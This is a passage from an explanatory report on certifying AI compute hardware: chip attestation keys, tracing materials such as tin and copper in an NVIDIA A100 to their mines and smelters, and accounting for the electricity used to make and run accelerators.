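Workload certificates depend on the same key. In the design that O'Gara and colleagues describe, meters on the chip count clock cycles or another sign of computing activity. Ideally, the readings are collected in a protected area of the chip that its owner can't tamper with. The chip signs them with its device key, and a regulator checks the signature using a public key it received beforehand. The signature shows which chip produced the reading, but only if the key is known to belong to that chip, and without that link the reading has no value as evidence.

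O'Gara and colleagues separate three uses that need different technology. Compute accounting measures how much work a chip did. Workload classification distinguishes AI training from other jobs, using signs such as the number of accelerators and the pattern of traffic between them. Detailed verification checks facts about the model or its data, such as whether a developer ran a particular safety test. Compute accounting matters most for tracing energy, and O'Gara and colleagues mention environmental tracking as a possible use.

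Companies already sell some of the technology this requires. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* describes a setup in which the operator signs the software for a job, and a key service applies a policy that checks both the main processor and the GPU. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026), a draft by employees of Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA, proposes a common format for the combined results of such checks on Microsoft's Azure cloud.

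If each chip's device key also appeared in its manufacturing record, an auditor could trace a training run back to the fabs. Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 accelerators for three months and presents a signed workload certificate from each. The auditor could use the keys to find the manufacturing records, and from those the wafer lots and plants. If the accelerators last five years, the run used 3 of their 60 months, or 5 percent of their working lives. The auditor could then assign the run 5 percent of the materials and energy that went into making them, equivalent to making 500 accelerators. The auditor could also detect a run that used chips with no custody records.

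The weak point is completeness, because the developer might have used 12,000 accelerators and presented certificates only for the 10,000 with good documentation. O'Gara and colleagues recognise this risk of selective reporting and suggest that auditors also verify which chips the developer had connected to each other. That is hard because a switch or a network card has information only about the devices directly attached to it. A developer could also split the work between several data centres or tamper with the meters.

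The more recent *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) is cautious for similar reasons. It rates twenty ways to monitor, verify or control AI models in use. Fifteen rely on technology that a major provider already runs commercially, but Ansari finds none adequate against a state that operates the hardware and wants to cheat. The ratings are largely one researcher's judgement, although a second rater agreed exactly on five of a sample of seven. They cover the use of models, not their training, but a chip's owner has the same physical access in both cases.

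### Who vouches for the key

Relying on a device key instead of a label means trusting the company that certified the key. NVIDIA issues its devices' certificates, publishes the reference values for their firmware, reports which certificates it has revoked, and runs a remote service that checks the GPUs' signed messages. Intel has a separate verification service for its own processors, but in the joint arrangement it describes, NVIDIA's service still checks the GPU. If an insider at NVIDIA certified keys for counterfeit chips, those chips would pass every check.

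The Open Compute Project draft, whose contributors work at AMD, NVIDIA, Google and Broadcom, would reduce this dependence. A data-centre operator would check a device once on delivery, using the maker's certificate and any other evidence it has, and then issue its own certificate for the device's key. If someone later compromised the maker's signing system, the operator could still rely on the devices it had already accepted. The operator's certificate would also help with custody by recording which company had accepted which device. It would not show where the device was, since a chip can answer a challenge from anywhere with a network connection.

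Several sections of the draft are still unwritten, and not all current products allow this. NVIDIA says it does not support attestation certificates from anyone else for the separate security chips that protect some of its equipment. It also says that its remote service collects the internet address and unique identity of each GPU that uses it, so the company may learn roughly where its customers' chips are running.

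Device keys can also be stolen. Attackers with physical access have extracted secret keys from trusted hardware already in use. Whoever has the key can make another device answer in the original's place, and the verifier will see a valid signature. To protect against theft in transit, the Open Compute Project draft suggests relying on a key that depends on both the factory secret and a random value the new owner can write into the chip on arrival. A thief who had already copied the factory secret could not compute that key. This doesn't help when the owner wants to cheat, as in smuggling.

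A chip also has to be running to sign anything. A customs officer with a sealed crate of accelerators can scan the labels, but can't challenge the keys without unpacking the devices and powering them on. Printed numbers would therefore remain useful at borders and in warehouses, and the key would provide a stronger check later.

### Why the key cannot reach the materials

Even a perfect key would not show where a chip's materials came from. A GPU's measurements are hashes of its firmware and settings, and the tin in its solder affects neither. Two accelerators with the same design and firmware would both pass attestation, even if one contained tin from an audited mine and the other contained tin from a banned mine. Electricity presents a similar problem, because a meter can record how much power a chip draws but not which plant generated it.

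The maker could store a statement in the chip about where its tin came from and have the chip sign it. The general model from Birkholz and colleagues would allow this, since it leaves the content of the claims open. But the chip can't check the statement, so its signature would add no evidence about the mine beyond what the maker's suppliers had said.

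## The case for tracing materials back to their source

A chain of custody that starts at the fab cannot show where the materials came from, because by then miners have dug the ore, smelters have melted it and traders have sold the metal. On this argument, only the companies that handled the material while its origin was still known can supply evidence about the mine, so a certificate needs their records to support a claim about the material's origin.

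### What an A100 contains

The best public measurements are for NVIDIA's A100, an accelerator released in 2020. For *More than Carbon*, Falk, Ekchajzer and colleagues (2025) took one apart and had a laboratory analyse each group of parts. *From FLOPs to Footprints* (Falk, Corrêa and colleagues, 2025) gives the results element by element. The laboratory ground up the parts, burned off the plastic at 500°C and dissolved samples in three mixtures of acid. It then heated the solutions in a plasma and identified the elements by the light they gave off. It found 32 elements. The table shows the mass in grams of the five that weighed the most in total, plus gold.

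| Element | Heat sink | Circuit board | GPU chip and memory | Power packages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 1,300 | 68.7 | 0.08 | 5.99 | 1,374 |
| Iron | 1.58 | 41.7 | 0.002 | 2.20 | 45.5 |
| Tin | 9.20 | 8.50 | 2.17 | 0.40 | 20.3 |
| Silicon | 0 | 9.37 | 3.70 | 0.33 | 13.4 |
| Nickel | 8.55 | 2.05 | 0.08 | 0.38 | 11.1 |
| Gold | 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.043 |

Copper makes up 91 percent of the card's mass, and about 95 percent of that copper is in the heat sink, the metal block that carries heat away from the chip. Ten thousand of these cards would contain 13.7 tonnes of copper, about 200 kilograms of tin and less than half a kilogram of gold. Newer accelerators have different cooling and packaging, so their proportions of these metals will differ.

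The published table has no entry for tantalum, tungsten, gallium or any of the rare earths, a group of metals common in magnets and lasers, even though the laboratory chose one of its acid mixtures partly to pick up tantalum and gallium. The card could still contain these metals, because the analysis could not account for 1.7 to 7.6 percent of the mass of each group of parts, and the metal in the tiny contacts inside a chip weighs very little. An issuer therefore can't rely on a test like this to certify that an accelerator is free of tantalum, and needs parts lists from the component makers.

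The measurements also leave out the material that factories wasted. In *More than Carbon*, Falk and colleagues add an estimated loss for each element, assuming that manufacturers waste less of an expensive metal than of a cheap one. This assumption seems reasonable, but a certificate covering the materials used to make a chip would need the factories' own purchasing and waste records.

The parts of a graphics card that cause most of its production emissions contain little of its metal. *The Rising Unsustainability of AI Graphics Cards Production* (2026) cites figures for the A100 in which the GPU and its memory account for nearly all the production emissions, while the heat sink and circuit board account for nearly all the depletion of metal resources. A certificate for the die alone would cover most of the emissions from making the card but almost none of the metal.

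Estimates based on typical electronics can also be quite inaccurate. When Falk and colleagues replaced generic data with their own measurements, the carbon estimate changed only modestly, but the estimated depletion of minerals and metals rose by 33 percent. NVIDIA could probably provide better figures. It has published a carbon footprint for a server board with eight H100s, based partly on supplier information about the composition of critical components. *More than Carbon* calls this the industry's first such report on an AI server, but says it gives too little detail about the hardware and assumptions for anyone to reproduce it. Even less data is available on the rest of the data centre. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a review of AI's environmental risks, notes the shortage of data on AI data centres and uses studies of standard rack servers instead.

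Companies that do trace materials concentrate on a few metals. NVIDIA's *Responsible Minerals Policy* (2023) applies to suppliers of materials that contain gold, tantalum, tungsten, cobalt or tin. In the A100, the measured gold, cobalt and tin together weigh about 20 grams of a roughly 1.5-kilogram total. This focus is reasonable because the policy is aimed at minerals that may finance armed conflict, which they can do even in small amounts. But if a certificate stated that the maker had traced "all covered minerals", a buyer could easily think this included the copper.

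### Five kinds of record

Tech Against Trafficking, a coalition of technology companies, published a traceability standard for AI providers in March 2026. Sayari's *Securing the $10 Trillion AI Supply Chain* (2026) summarises the standard. Sayari sells supply-chain data and offers its own products as a way to meet the standard, so it has a commercial interest in how companies read it. According to Sayari, AI providers and their supply-chain partners must keep five types of record and be able to pass them on. The right-hand column below applies each type to the tin in an accelerator's solder.

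| Record | Contents | Example for the tin in solder |
|---|---|---|
| Digital corporate record | The legal entity behind a facility, its owners and who controls it | The company that owns the smelter |
| Digital facility record | Location, certifications, links to state-owned or restricted companies | The smelter's address and permits |
| Hardware bill of materials or digital product passport | Components, linked to data on their origin and compliance | 20 grams of tin, the solder maker and the smelter |
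| Digital traceability event | Time-stamped log of events in the product's life | The date a cloud company bought the accelerator |
| Digital conformity credential | Machine-readable statement that a facility meets a standard | The result of the smelter's last audit |

The bill of materials matters most for origin because it is the only one of the five that connects a substance to a product. Without it, a buyer could have a perfect file on a smelter but no reason to think the smelter's tin was in the accelerator. The corporate record addresses a problem that NIST's handover format largely doesn't cover. A sanctioned owner can trade through a new company with a clean name, and a record with only the new name would pass every check.

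Sayari says the standard only requires companies to connect data they already have in their purchasing and product systems. It also says that the bill of materials is the record most organisations are furthest from being able to produce. Both statements can be true of a large server maker whose data sits in separate systems. They are harder to reconcile for a solder maker that pours tin from several smelters into one pot, because that company has never known which smelter's tin went to which customer and so has no such data to connect.

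There may also be a gap in the records near the mine. Sayari's examples of traceability events are procurement, configuration changes and decommissioning, which all happen to finished equipment. The sale of a truckload of ore to a smelter would need a record too. NIST's draft framework similarly left its record for raw materials to future work.

Much of the standard's structure seems to come from the *UN Transparency Protocol*, a more general standard from UN/CEFACT, the United Nations body for trade procedures and electronic business. The protocol includes a digital product passport, a digital conformity credential and digital traceability events, and three of the five record types in Sayari's summary have the same names. Sayari doesn't mention the protocol, but says the AI standard builds on existing conventions such as EPCIS, a common format for recording supply-chain events. UN/CEFACT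 lists the ISO version of EPCIS as a related standard. If the formats match, a smelter could issue one credential and use it for both a carmaker and a chipmaker, which would matter to the smelter because AI hardware is a small part of its business.

The protocol is voluntary and covers the format of the records and how to check who issued them. The Responsible Business Alliance, an industry group, has developed a version for the car and electronics industries and is piloting it in mineral supply chains. A company attaches a credential to a shipment as a bar code, QR code or link, and the next company scans it, checks it and passes it on. This would replace the spreadsheets and PDFs that each buyer now collects separately, but false statements would be as easy to pass on as true ones.

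### Why auditors go to the smelter

Tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold reach the electronics industry through smelters or refiners. Because these mix ore from many mines, the smelter's purchase ledger is the last place where an auditor can match metal to individual mines. The ledger has a seller, a weight and papers for each lot. A chip company is several transactions further down the supply chain and usually has no contract with the smelter.

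The Responsible Minerals Initiative, an industry group, runs the main audit programme. Under its *RMAP Global Responsible Sourcing Due Diligence Standard for Mineral Supply Chains* (2021), auditors from approved firms check whether a company has put in place due diligence that follows guidance from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an association of mostly rich countries. Due diligence means finding out about suppliers, judging the risks and acting on them. A smelter can pass because it has sound procedures for questioning its suppliers, even though the auditor has not traced every lot to a mine. A certificate that cites the audit should describe it as an audit of the smelter's procedures.

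An audit also doesn't necessarily tell the public where the ore came from. The OECD recommends that smelters and refiners disclose the country of origin through existing audit programmes, which suggests that many do not yet do so. It also recommends more detailed disclosure to regulators when trade data and a company's account don't match. Comparing the two would be a useful check because the smelter doesn't control the trade data. For example, if a smelter reports 500 tonnes of ore from a country whose customs office recorded exports of 200, regulators could ask the smelter to explain the other 300.

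The OECD also suggests that governments buy from a list of recognised smelters, similar to the "Smelter White List" envisaged in the European Union's rules on conflict minerals. With such a list, a compute certificate's material-origin claim would be reduced to whether each smelter in the bill of materials is on the list, which a computer can check. This would support the claim that the metal came from recognised smelters, but a buyer who wants to know which mine it came from would need more information.

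### How often companies find the origin

Since 2014, companies that file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission have had to report on these four metals if their products need them. According to NVIDIA's filing for 2024, a company must first make a good-faith inquiry into whether the minerals came from the Democratic Republic of the Congo or a neighbouring country, or from recycled or scrap sources. In some cases it must then carry out due diligence on their source and chain of custody.

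Chip companies trace their materials by asking their suppliers, who ask theirs. Applied Materials, which makes equipment for fabs, says its inquiry "necessarily relies on the cooperation of our direct suppliers" and on what those suppliers disclose about smelters further up the supply chain. The chipmaker NXP followed the OECD's guidance for "downstream" purchasers in its report for 2025. Asking suppliers can produce a list of smelters that is accurate but too long. A capacitor maker that buys from twenty smelters can truthfully name all twenty without knowing which of them supplied the metal in a particular part. The chip company then combines that list with those from its other suppliers.

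The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) estimates the results from samples of the filings, which come from companies in many industries. In 2023, about 63 percent of companies reached a preliminary conclusion about origin from their first inquiries, according to GAO's *Conflict Minerals*. Of the companies that went on to due diligence, about 62 percent could not determine the source. That share was 67 percent in 2015 (GAO, 2016), 44 percent in 2020 (GAO, *Conflict Minerals*, 2021), and 53 percent in 2022 (GAO's *Conflict Minerals* review of that year).

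The percentages apply only to companies that reached the second stage, and those companies may have had the harder cases. In 2015, 79 percent of filers carried out due diligence and 67 percent of those could not confirm the source, or about 53 percent of all filers. The figures count companies, so they don't show what share of the tin in AI hardware has a known origin. Still, after a decade of filings, the failure rate in 2023 was nearly as high as in 2015. About 97 percent of the companies that did due diligence in 2015 could not tell whether their minerals had financed or benefited armed groups, which was the question that led to the rule.

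Technology companies seem to do little tracing beyond their direct suppliers. In a 2025 benchmark, KnowTheChain, which rates companies on forced labour, found that only LG Electronics and Nokia, 4 percent of the companies it assessed, had identified suppliers further up the supply chain by tracing parts or components.

These filings can be used to argue for or against requiring a compute certificate to name the source of materials. A sceptic would say that if most companies can't find the source after due diligence, they will leave the entry blank or invent an answer. Supporters of tracing would reply that the filings report what companies learn from yearly questionnaires, long after the metal has been mixed, and that records made at each sale would work better. The supporters are probably right that timing matters, but exchanging records faster would not help where a smelter never separated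 the lots. To avoid false answers, the certificate therefore has to allow "unknown". It also needs an entry for recycled metal, which can't be traced to a single mine.

### The mass-balance limit

Under mass balance, where certified and other material may mix, a simple limit shows whether a smelter has certified too much. Suppose that over one year

- *C* is the metal contained in the certified ore it receives,
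- *y* is its yield, the share of that metal it recovers,
- *S*₀ is its stock of certified metal at the start of the year, and
- *S*₁ is its stock of certified metal at the end.

The certified ore can produce at most *y* × *C* tonnes of metal. The smelter can add what it had left from the previous year, and has to subtract what it has not yet sold. The certified metal it sells, *O*, therefore has to satisfy

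*O* ≤ *y* × *C* + *S*₀ − *S*₁

Suppose a smelter receives ore containing 100 tonnes of certified tin and 300 tonnes of other tin, recovers 95 percent and holds no stock. It produces 0.95 × 400 = 380 tonnes and may certify at most 0.95 × 100 = 95 of them. If it instead started the year with 10 tonnes of certified tin in stock and ended with 4, the limit would be 95 + 10 − 4 = 101 tonnes. An auditor can show from weights alone that a certificate for more than the limit is wrong.

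The calculation must use the weight of the metal, but traders weigh ore concentrate, which also contains other minerals. If the smelter had received 100 tonnes of certified concentrate containing 60 percent tin, the limit would be 0.95 × 60 = 57 tonnes. A clerk who entered the gross weight would set the limit at 95 tonnes, which is 38 tonnes too high.

Yields can also differ between ores. If the smelter recovers only 90 percent of the tin from the certified ore and about 97 percent from the rest, its total output is still 380 tonnes, an overall yield of 95 percent. An auditor who looks only at totals will credit the certified ore with 95 tonnes of tin when it produced 90. The auditor can reduce this error by asking for separate assays (laboratory tests of metal content) and trial results for each type of ore.

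The length of the accounting period also matters. A smelter that balances its books once a year could sell 95 tonnes of tin as certified in January and buy the certified ore in December. The annual account would be correct, even though the smelter had no certified tin at the time of sale. Each customer sees only its own purchase, so two customers who each buy 95 tonnes of certified tin would both have correct paperwork. Someone has to add up all the sales to check that the smelter hasn't sold more certified tin than its certified ore could produce.

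Mass balance is a particularly weak test for AI hardware because the quantities are small. At 20.3 grams per card, 95 tonnes of certified tin would cover about 4.7 million A100s, before manufacturing losses. A solder maker with thousands of customers could assign its certified tin to the few who ask for it and sell the rest as uncertified, without changing where it buys. The accelerator maker's claim would be valid under the rules, but mining would not change. Copper is harder to cover this way because the same 4.7 million cards contain about 6,400 tonnes of it.

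### False origins at the mine

The limit catches a smelter that certifies more than it received, but it can't show whether the ore came from the stated mine. If a trader mixes 20 tonnes of tin from a banned mine into the certified deliveries, the smelter records 120 tonnes of certified input and 280 of other input. It may then certify 114 tonnes, and its books still balance.

Tagging schemes are meant to prevent this. An agent at an approved mine attaches a numbered tag to each bag of ore and records the number, and the buyer checks the tags on arrival. But the number identifies only the tag, and ore has no equivalent of a secret key that could identify it. Anyone who obtains spare tags can attach them to bags from elsewhere, much as the reseller in the previous section could print one serial number on eleven accelerators.

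An auditor can apply the same arithmetic to the mine. If a pit can produce 8 tonnes a month and its tags appear on 20 tonnes, at least 12 tonnes came from somewhere else. The auditor needs a production estimate that doesn't come from the people who hand out the tags. Some commercial systems could help. *Assessing digital traceability systems for critical mineral value chains* (2026), from the Belgian research institute IPIS and its partners, describes one from Argos Inspection and Technologies that monitors stocks of bulk commodities with sensors, drones and spatial scanning. A scan can show that a stockpile has shrunk by 50 tonnes. The system works less well where hundreds of people dig by hand at scattered sites, and it can't identify the pit a bag came from.

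The study, published by BMZ, the German development ministry, covers 27 such systems and draws on more than 20 interviews. It focuses particularly on small-scale miners and producing countries, who would have to do much of the recording. *OECD* (Gonzalez, 2026), a news report on that organisation's findings, describes growing use of traceability for lithium and nickel, though cost, incompatible systems and gaps in the data still hinder it. An A100 contains only 11 grams of nickel and less than a tenth of a gram of lithium.

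False origin is a real risk. GAO names smuggling as an obstacle to tracing these minerals, especially gold. KnowTheChain reports that in December 2024, lawyers for the Congolese government announced criminal complaints against Apple's subsidiaries in France and Belgium. They alleged that the company had used conflict minerals "laundered through international supply chains" and had misled consumers about how clean its supply chains were. Apple disputed the allegations, which are not findings, but the complaints show what a company risks when it presents its suppliers' statements about a mine as its own.

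A laboratory test could check where ore came from without relying on anyone's statement. Deposits differ in their trace elements and isotopes (forms of the same element with different masses), so an analyst can compare a sample with reference samples from known mines and judge whether it could have come from the mine on the tag. The test only works if the reference collection includes the relevant mines, because ore from a new, unsampled pit may resemble ore from an approved mine.

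Even a fairly accurate test would produce many false alarms if cheating were rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 bags have false tags, and the test flags 90 percent of those bags and 5 percent of the rest. It would flag 18 bags with false tags and 49 with correct ones, so nearly three in four flagged bags would have correct tags. A buyer who rejected every flagged bag would mostly punish miners who had done nothing wrong. A flag would be more useful as a reason to visit the mine.

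Fingerprinting becomes much harder after smelting. Suppose an isotope measurement gives 10 for mine A, 20 for mine B and 14 for mine C, and that a melt's value is the average of its sources, weighted by how much metal each contributed. A value of 17 could come from 30 percent A and 70 percent B, since 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 20 = 17. It could also come from equal parts of B and C, with no metal from A, since 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 14 = 17. In general, *k* independent measurements can determine the shares of at most *k* + 1 known sources, so a melt from 40 mines would need 39 independent measurements, all unaffected by the furnace. The A100 analysis measured the amount of each element and not its isotopes, so it would have given the same figure for the card's tin whichever mine the tin came from.

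For these reasons, a test of the finished accelerator can't replace records from the mine and the smelter, but it can check the quantities in a bill of materials. If the bill lists 5 grams of tin and a laboratory finds 20, the bill is wrong or incomplete.

### Laws that depend on origin

The value of a material-origin claim depends largely on what happens when a company doesn't know where a material came from. Under the US conflict-minerals rule, the company can say it doesn't know. The rule requires companies to inquire and disclose but does not ban the minerals. Reports for 2025 were due on 1 June 2026, and Applied Materials' *Conflict Minerals Report* (2026) was signed four days earlier. Skadden's *Conflict Minerals Disclosures Due June 1, 2026* (2026) reports that regulators were still not enforcing certain due-diligence provisions, although companies had to make a good-faith effort to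 find the country of origin.

Under the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, US customs presumes that goods with any input from Xinjiang in western China, or from listed companies, involve forced labour, and can keep them out unless the importer proves otherwise. Sayari's *$10T Supply Chain* argues that the importer needs documents tracing the material to its source to overcome this presumption, and that neither a supplier's questionnaire nor a map based on probable links is enough. Sayari sells such documentation, but the law itself puts the burden of proof on the importer. An importer that doesn't know where an input came from is therefore in a weak position if customs officers suspect it came from Xinjiang.

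Customs has used the law often. By February 2025, it had stopped more than 12,000 shipments worth over $3.68 billion, according to RFID Journal's *Amid Ongoing Forced Labor in Supply Chains, New Traceability Tools Offer Hope* (2025). In May 2026, Sayari reported that customs had reviewed more than 41,000 shipments and denied more than 23,000, with over $4 billion in goods at risk. The sources may count different things, since the number of shipments grew much faster than their value. Both sets of figures cover goods of every kind, including food and aluminium foil, so they don't show how often the law has delayed AI hardware.

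More such laws are likely. *Human Rights in the AI Supply Chain* (2026), a law article, notes that many countries have or are developing laws that require companies to look for human-rights abuses among their suppliers. Under export controls on a mineral, such as China's on rare earths, an exporter has to know whether a product contains the mineral, and how much, before asking where it came from. The A100 analysis would not settle this, because it has no entry for any rare earth and leaves a few percent of the mass unexplained.

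A law that applies to any input from a region also limits which custody model a certificate can use. If the ores mixed evenly in the furnace, about 71 of the 95 tonnes of tin that the smelter sold as certified under mass balance came from uncertified ore. If some of that ore came from Xinjiang, the importer would hold a valid certificate for metal that the law presumes was made with forced labour. To rebut that presumption, the importer would need segregated or identity-preserved tin from a smelter that had kept the banned ore out of the furnace.

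## How a certificate can account for energy

An energy claim states how much electricity a piece of hardware used and where that electricity came from. A meter can measure the amount. The source is harder to establish than a metal's, because wind and coal power can't be kept apart once they are on the same grid, as a refiner can do with two lots of tin.

### The energy to make a chip and the energy to run it

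Meters at the foundry, the memory makers and the packager record the electricity used to make an accelerator, and a meter at the data centre records the electricity it uses in operation. NVIDIA therefore has to ask its suppliers for the manufacturing figures and would have to ask its customers for the operating figures.

Running a chip takes far more energy than making it. In *Life-Cycle Emissions of AI Hardware*, Schneider, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured power use across Google's fleet of TPUs, the company's own AI accelerators. They estimate that running a TPU v5p for six years causes emissions of 11,532 kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent, a unit that counts each greenhouse gas as the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect. At the 366 grams per kilowatt-hour they assumed, this is about 31,500 kilowatt-hours per chip, including its share of the server and the cooling.

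Few published sources report the energy used to make an accelerator in kilowatt-hours. *Chipping Point* (W., J. and colleagues, 2025), a Greenpeace East Asia report, estimates the electricity used to make the main NVIDIA and AMD models from wafer demand and typical factory consumption. The total rose from 218 gigawatt-hours in 2023 to nearly 984 in 2024. Taiwan accounted for 376 gigawatt-hours of the 2024 total, and fossil fuels generated 83 percent of its electricity in 2023.

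Combining this with *The Rising Unsustainability of AI Graphics Cards Production* gives a rough energy figure per chip. The paper estimates that making the AI cards NVIDIA sold in the year to September 2024 caused 698,000 tonnes of emissions. At its figure of 225 kilograms for an H100, that is about 3.1 million cards, so 984 gigawatt-hours works out to about 320 kilowatt-hours per card. The periods and products don't match exactly, so the true figure could easily be half or double that. An H100 running at its full 700 watts would use 320 kilowatt-hours in 19 days.

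Most other estimates are of carbon emissions rather than energy. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) and *Measured from the feed* (2026), a study of AI video generation, give figures for the H100 that include part of the surrounding server.

| Estimate for one H100 | kg of CO₂ equivalent | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | 164 | An eighth of a board with eight GPUs |
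| *The Rising Unsustainability of AI Graphics Cards Production* | 225 | The card, modelled from die area and memory size |
| *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* | 514 | NVIDIA's figure plus a quarter of the host server |
| *Measured from the feed* | 886 | The card plus an eighth of the host server |

The two lowest figures differ mostly in their estimates for memory, which accounts for 68 kilograms in NVIDIA's analysis and 176 in the other. The two highest are larger mainly because they include a share of the server. A certificate that gave any of these figures without stating what the figure covers would be nearly useless for comparing two products.

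NVIDIA's suppliers evidently have energy data. For its newer B200 board, NVIDIA reports a carbon footprint of 2,274 kilograms for eight GPUs, or 284 each, and says it collected data on composition and production energy for components making up over 90 percent of the product's weight. That percentage can overstate how much of the footprint the data covers, because memory is light but accounts for 49 percent of emissions. The summary gives only carbon, which readers can't convert to kilowatt-hours because some of the emissions come from materials and factory gases.

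### Why every source claim is an accounting claim

All the generators on a grid feed one network, and the current a fab draws depends on voltages and line resistances across that network. No measurement at the fab can show which power plant supplied the energy. An analyst can look for isotopes in ore to trace its origin, but a kilowatt-hour from a wind turbine is physically identical to one from a coal plant. *Certificates without Electrons?* (Golden, Balasubramanian and Balasubramanian, 2026) describes a renewable energy certificate as a claim about an electron "that has already gone wherever physics sent it".

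An off-grid data centre that runs entirely on its own solar panels and batteries does not need an accounting rule for its electricity. A data centre that also has a grid connection needs a rule for the electricity it imports.

Most companies follow the Greenhouse Gas (GHG) Protocol, which requires two figures for emissions from purchased electricity (Scope 2). According to GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026), the location-based method uses the average emissions of the grids where the company operates, and the market-based method uses the electricity it has contracted to buy. For the year to January 2025, NVIDIA reported 228,378 tonnes by the first method and zero by the second, for the same electricity. Over two years, its location-based figure rose by 60 percent, while its market-based figure fell from 60,671 tonnes to zero. Neither figure covers the fabs,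 whose emissions NVIDIA reports separately.

### From the meter to a cancelled certificate

An energy attribute certificate is a tradable record that a unit of electricity, usually one megawatt-hour, came from a stated source at a stated time. Europeans call it a guarantee of origin, and Americans call it a renewable energy certificate. It is the usual tool for book and claim, as when the distant fab bought certificates from the wind farm.

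Suppose the wind farm generated its 1,000 megawatt-hours in March. A registry, which has already checked the plant's type and location, receives the meter reading and issues 1,000 certificates to the farm's account, each with its own serial number. The farm sells them to a trader, who sells them to the fab, and the registry moves the serial numbers from one account to the next. The fab then cancels them, stating the site and period for which it is claiming the wind power. The registry marks the numbers as used and refuses to transfer them again.

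Cancelling a certificate prevents a second claim on it. If the trader had also promised the same certificates to a data centre, the data centre could not cancel them, because they would no longer be in the trader's account. A certificate that a company holds but has not cancelled supports no claim, because the company can still sell it. A compute certificate should cite the serial numbers of cancelled certificates so a verifier can look them up in the registry.

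The registry can't prevent double counting by customers who never buy certificates. Suppose a small grid supplies 100 megawatt-hours, 40 from wind and 60 from gas, and the gas emits 400 kilograms per megawatt-hour. Total emissions are 24,000 kilograms, an average of 240 per megawatt-hour. A fab uses 40 megawatt-hours, cancels all the wind certificates and reports zero emissions. If the other customers report their 60 megawatt-hours at the grid average, they report 14,400 kilograms, and no one reports the remaining 9,600.

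The remedy is a residual mix, the average for electricity that nobody has claimed. In this example, all the unclaimed electricity comes from gas, so the other customers would report 60 × 400 = 24,000 kilograms and the accounts would balance. The GHG Protocol has proposed that companies use a residual mix for any unmatched electricity or, where no residual mix exists, assume that the electricity came from fossil fuels.

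### Matching by the year or by the hour

The wind farm's certificates show that it generated power in March, but the fab may have used its electricity on windless nights. Under annual matching this makes no difference, because a company only has to cancel as many certificates as it used megawatt-hours over the year. Hourly matching counts certified generation only up to what the company used in the same hour. If *L*ₕ is the load in hour *h* and *G*ₕ the certified generation in that hour, then

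hourly matched share = Σₕ min(*L*ₕ, *G*ₕ) ÷ Σₕ *L*ₕ

Suppose a data centre draws a constant 100 megawatts and buys certificates from a solar farm that produces 300 megawatts for eight hours a day. The data centre uses 24 × 100 = 2,400 megawatt-hours a day and the farm produces 8 × 300 = 2,400, so daily matching covers all of its use. Hourly matching covers the data centre's 100 megawatts only during the eight sunny hours, which is 8 × 100 = 800 of the 2,400 megawatt-hours, or 33 percent.

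Buying certificates from a second, identical solar farm would leave the share at 33 percent, because the extra power would arrive at the same time of day. A battery that stored the 1,600 megawatt-hours of surplus and returned 90 percent of it at night would raise the share to (800 + 1,440) ÷ 2,400, or 93 percent.

Google has matched its annual electricity use with renewable purchases every year since 2017, but its hourly matching score for 2024 was 66 percent, according to *AI Data Centers and Power System Sustainability* (2026).

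Supporters of hourly matching argue that a company that claims to run on solar power should have solar power available when it is running. Annual matching lets it buy cheap midday power while other plants, often gas or coal, supply it at night. An hourly rule would give it a reason to pay for storage, or for plants that generate after dark. Supporters also want the generator in the same grid region as the user, or at least able to deliver power there. Schneider and colleagues note that current rules treat the United States and Canada as one market, although they contain many separate grids.

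*A smarter way to track and buy clean energy* (Stauffer, 2026) describes how Google tracks its energy supply with granular certificates, which record the hour of generation. In June 2026, the non-profit Climate Group started a coalition of companies for round-the-clock carbon-free power (BusinessGreen, *Climate Group launches 24/7 Carbon Free Coalition*, 2026).

Defenders of annual matching reply that the market-based method records what a company buys. Since no certificate traces electrons, they see no reason to require that a purchase coincide with use. They also fear that a strict rule would drive buyers away. The GHG Management Institute's *Limitations of Hourly Matching Claims Webinar* (2025) quotes the buyers' group CEBA, which calls stricter time and location rules "inefficient and infeasible for most buyers", and cites a survey in which nearly 80 percent of energy customers doubted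 they could obtain time-matched clean power within smaller market boundaries. These groups speak for the companies that would bear the cost, but the cost may still be real.

In *Alternative Position*, nine members of the GHG Protocol's Scope 2 Technical Working Group propose keeping annual matching as the default and making hourly matching optional. A coalition of 66 organisations has asked for the same, according to Morrison's *Coalition Aligns with Society Position on Scope 2 GHG Emissions Hourly Matching* (2026). Apple and Amazon have also warned that tougher rules would slow companies' purchases of clean energy.

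A third group would count avoided emissions instead of megawatt-hours. Suppose a new solar farm avoids 0.9 tonnes of emissions per megawatt-hour on a grid that runs mainly on coal, and 0.3 tonnes on a cleaner one. A data centre on the cleaner grid could then avoid three times as many emissions per megawatt-hour by financing solar power on the coal-heavy grid instead of its own. Amazon and Meta have backed this approach through the Emissions First Partnership. Its weakness is that avoided emissions depend on what would have happened without the farm, which no meter can record.

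Each method supports a different claim, so a certificate has to name the one it uses. Annual matching can support the claim that a company paid for as much clean power as it used, but claiming that an accelerator ran on solar power requires hourly matching within a region. Hourly records are the safer choice because anyone can add them up to get an annual total, which can't be broken back down into hours.

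### What companies have to disclose

The GHG Protocol's proposed revision of its 2015 guidance would have made hourly matching compulsory for large organisations. The consultation closed in January 2026 with nearly 1,100 responses, 62 percent of them from companies, industry groups and consultants. GHG Protocol reports that support for the hourly and regional requirements as proposed was low, and that companies and industry groups resisted hourly matching most strongly. Respondents broadly supported exempting most organisations from hourly matching and letting companies keep counting existing long-term contracts. The Protocol's chief executive, Tim Mohin, told Trellis that "the plurality of the respondents want a more rigorous standard" (Trellis' *GHG Protocol adjusts standards update timelines*). Both accounts can be accurate if many respondents wanted stricter rules but not the ones proposed.

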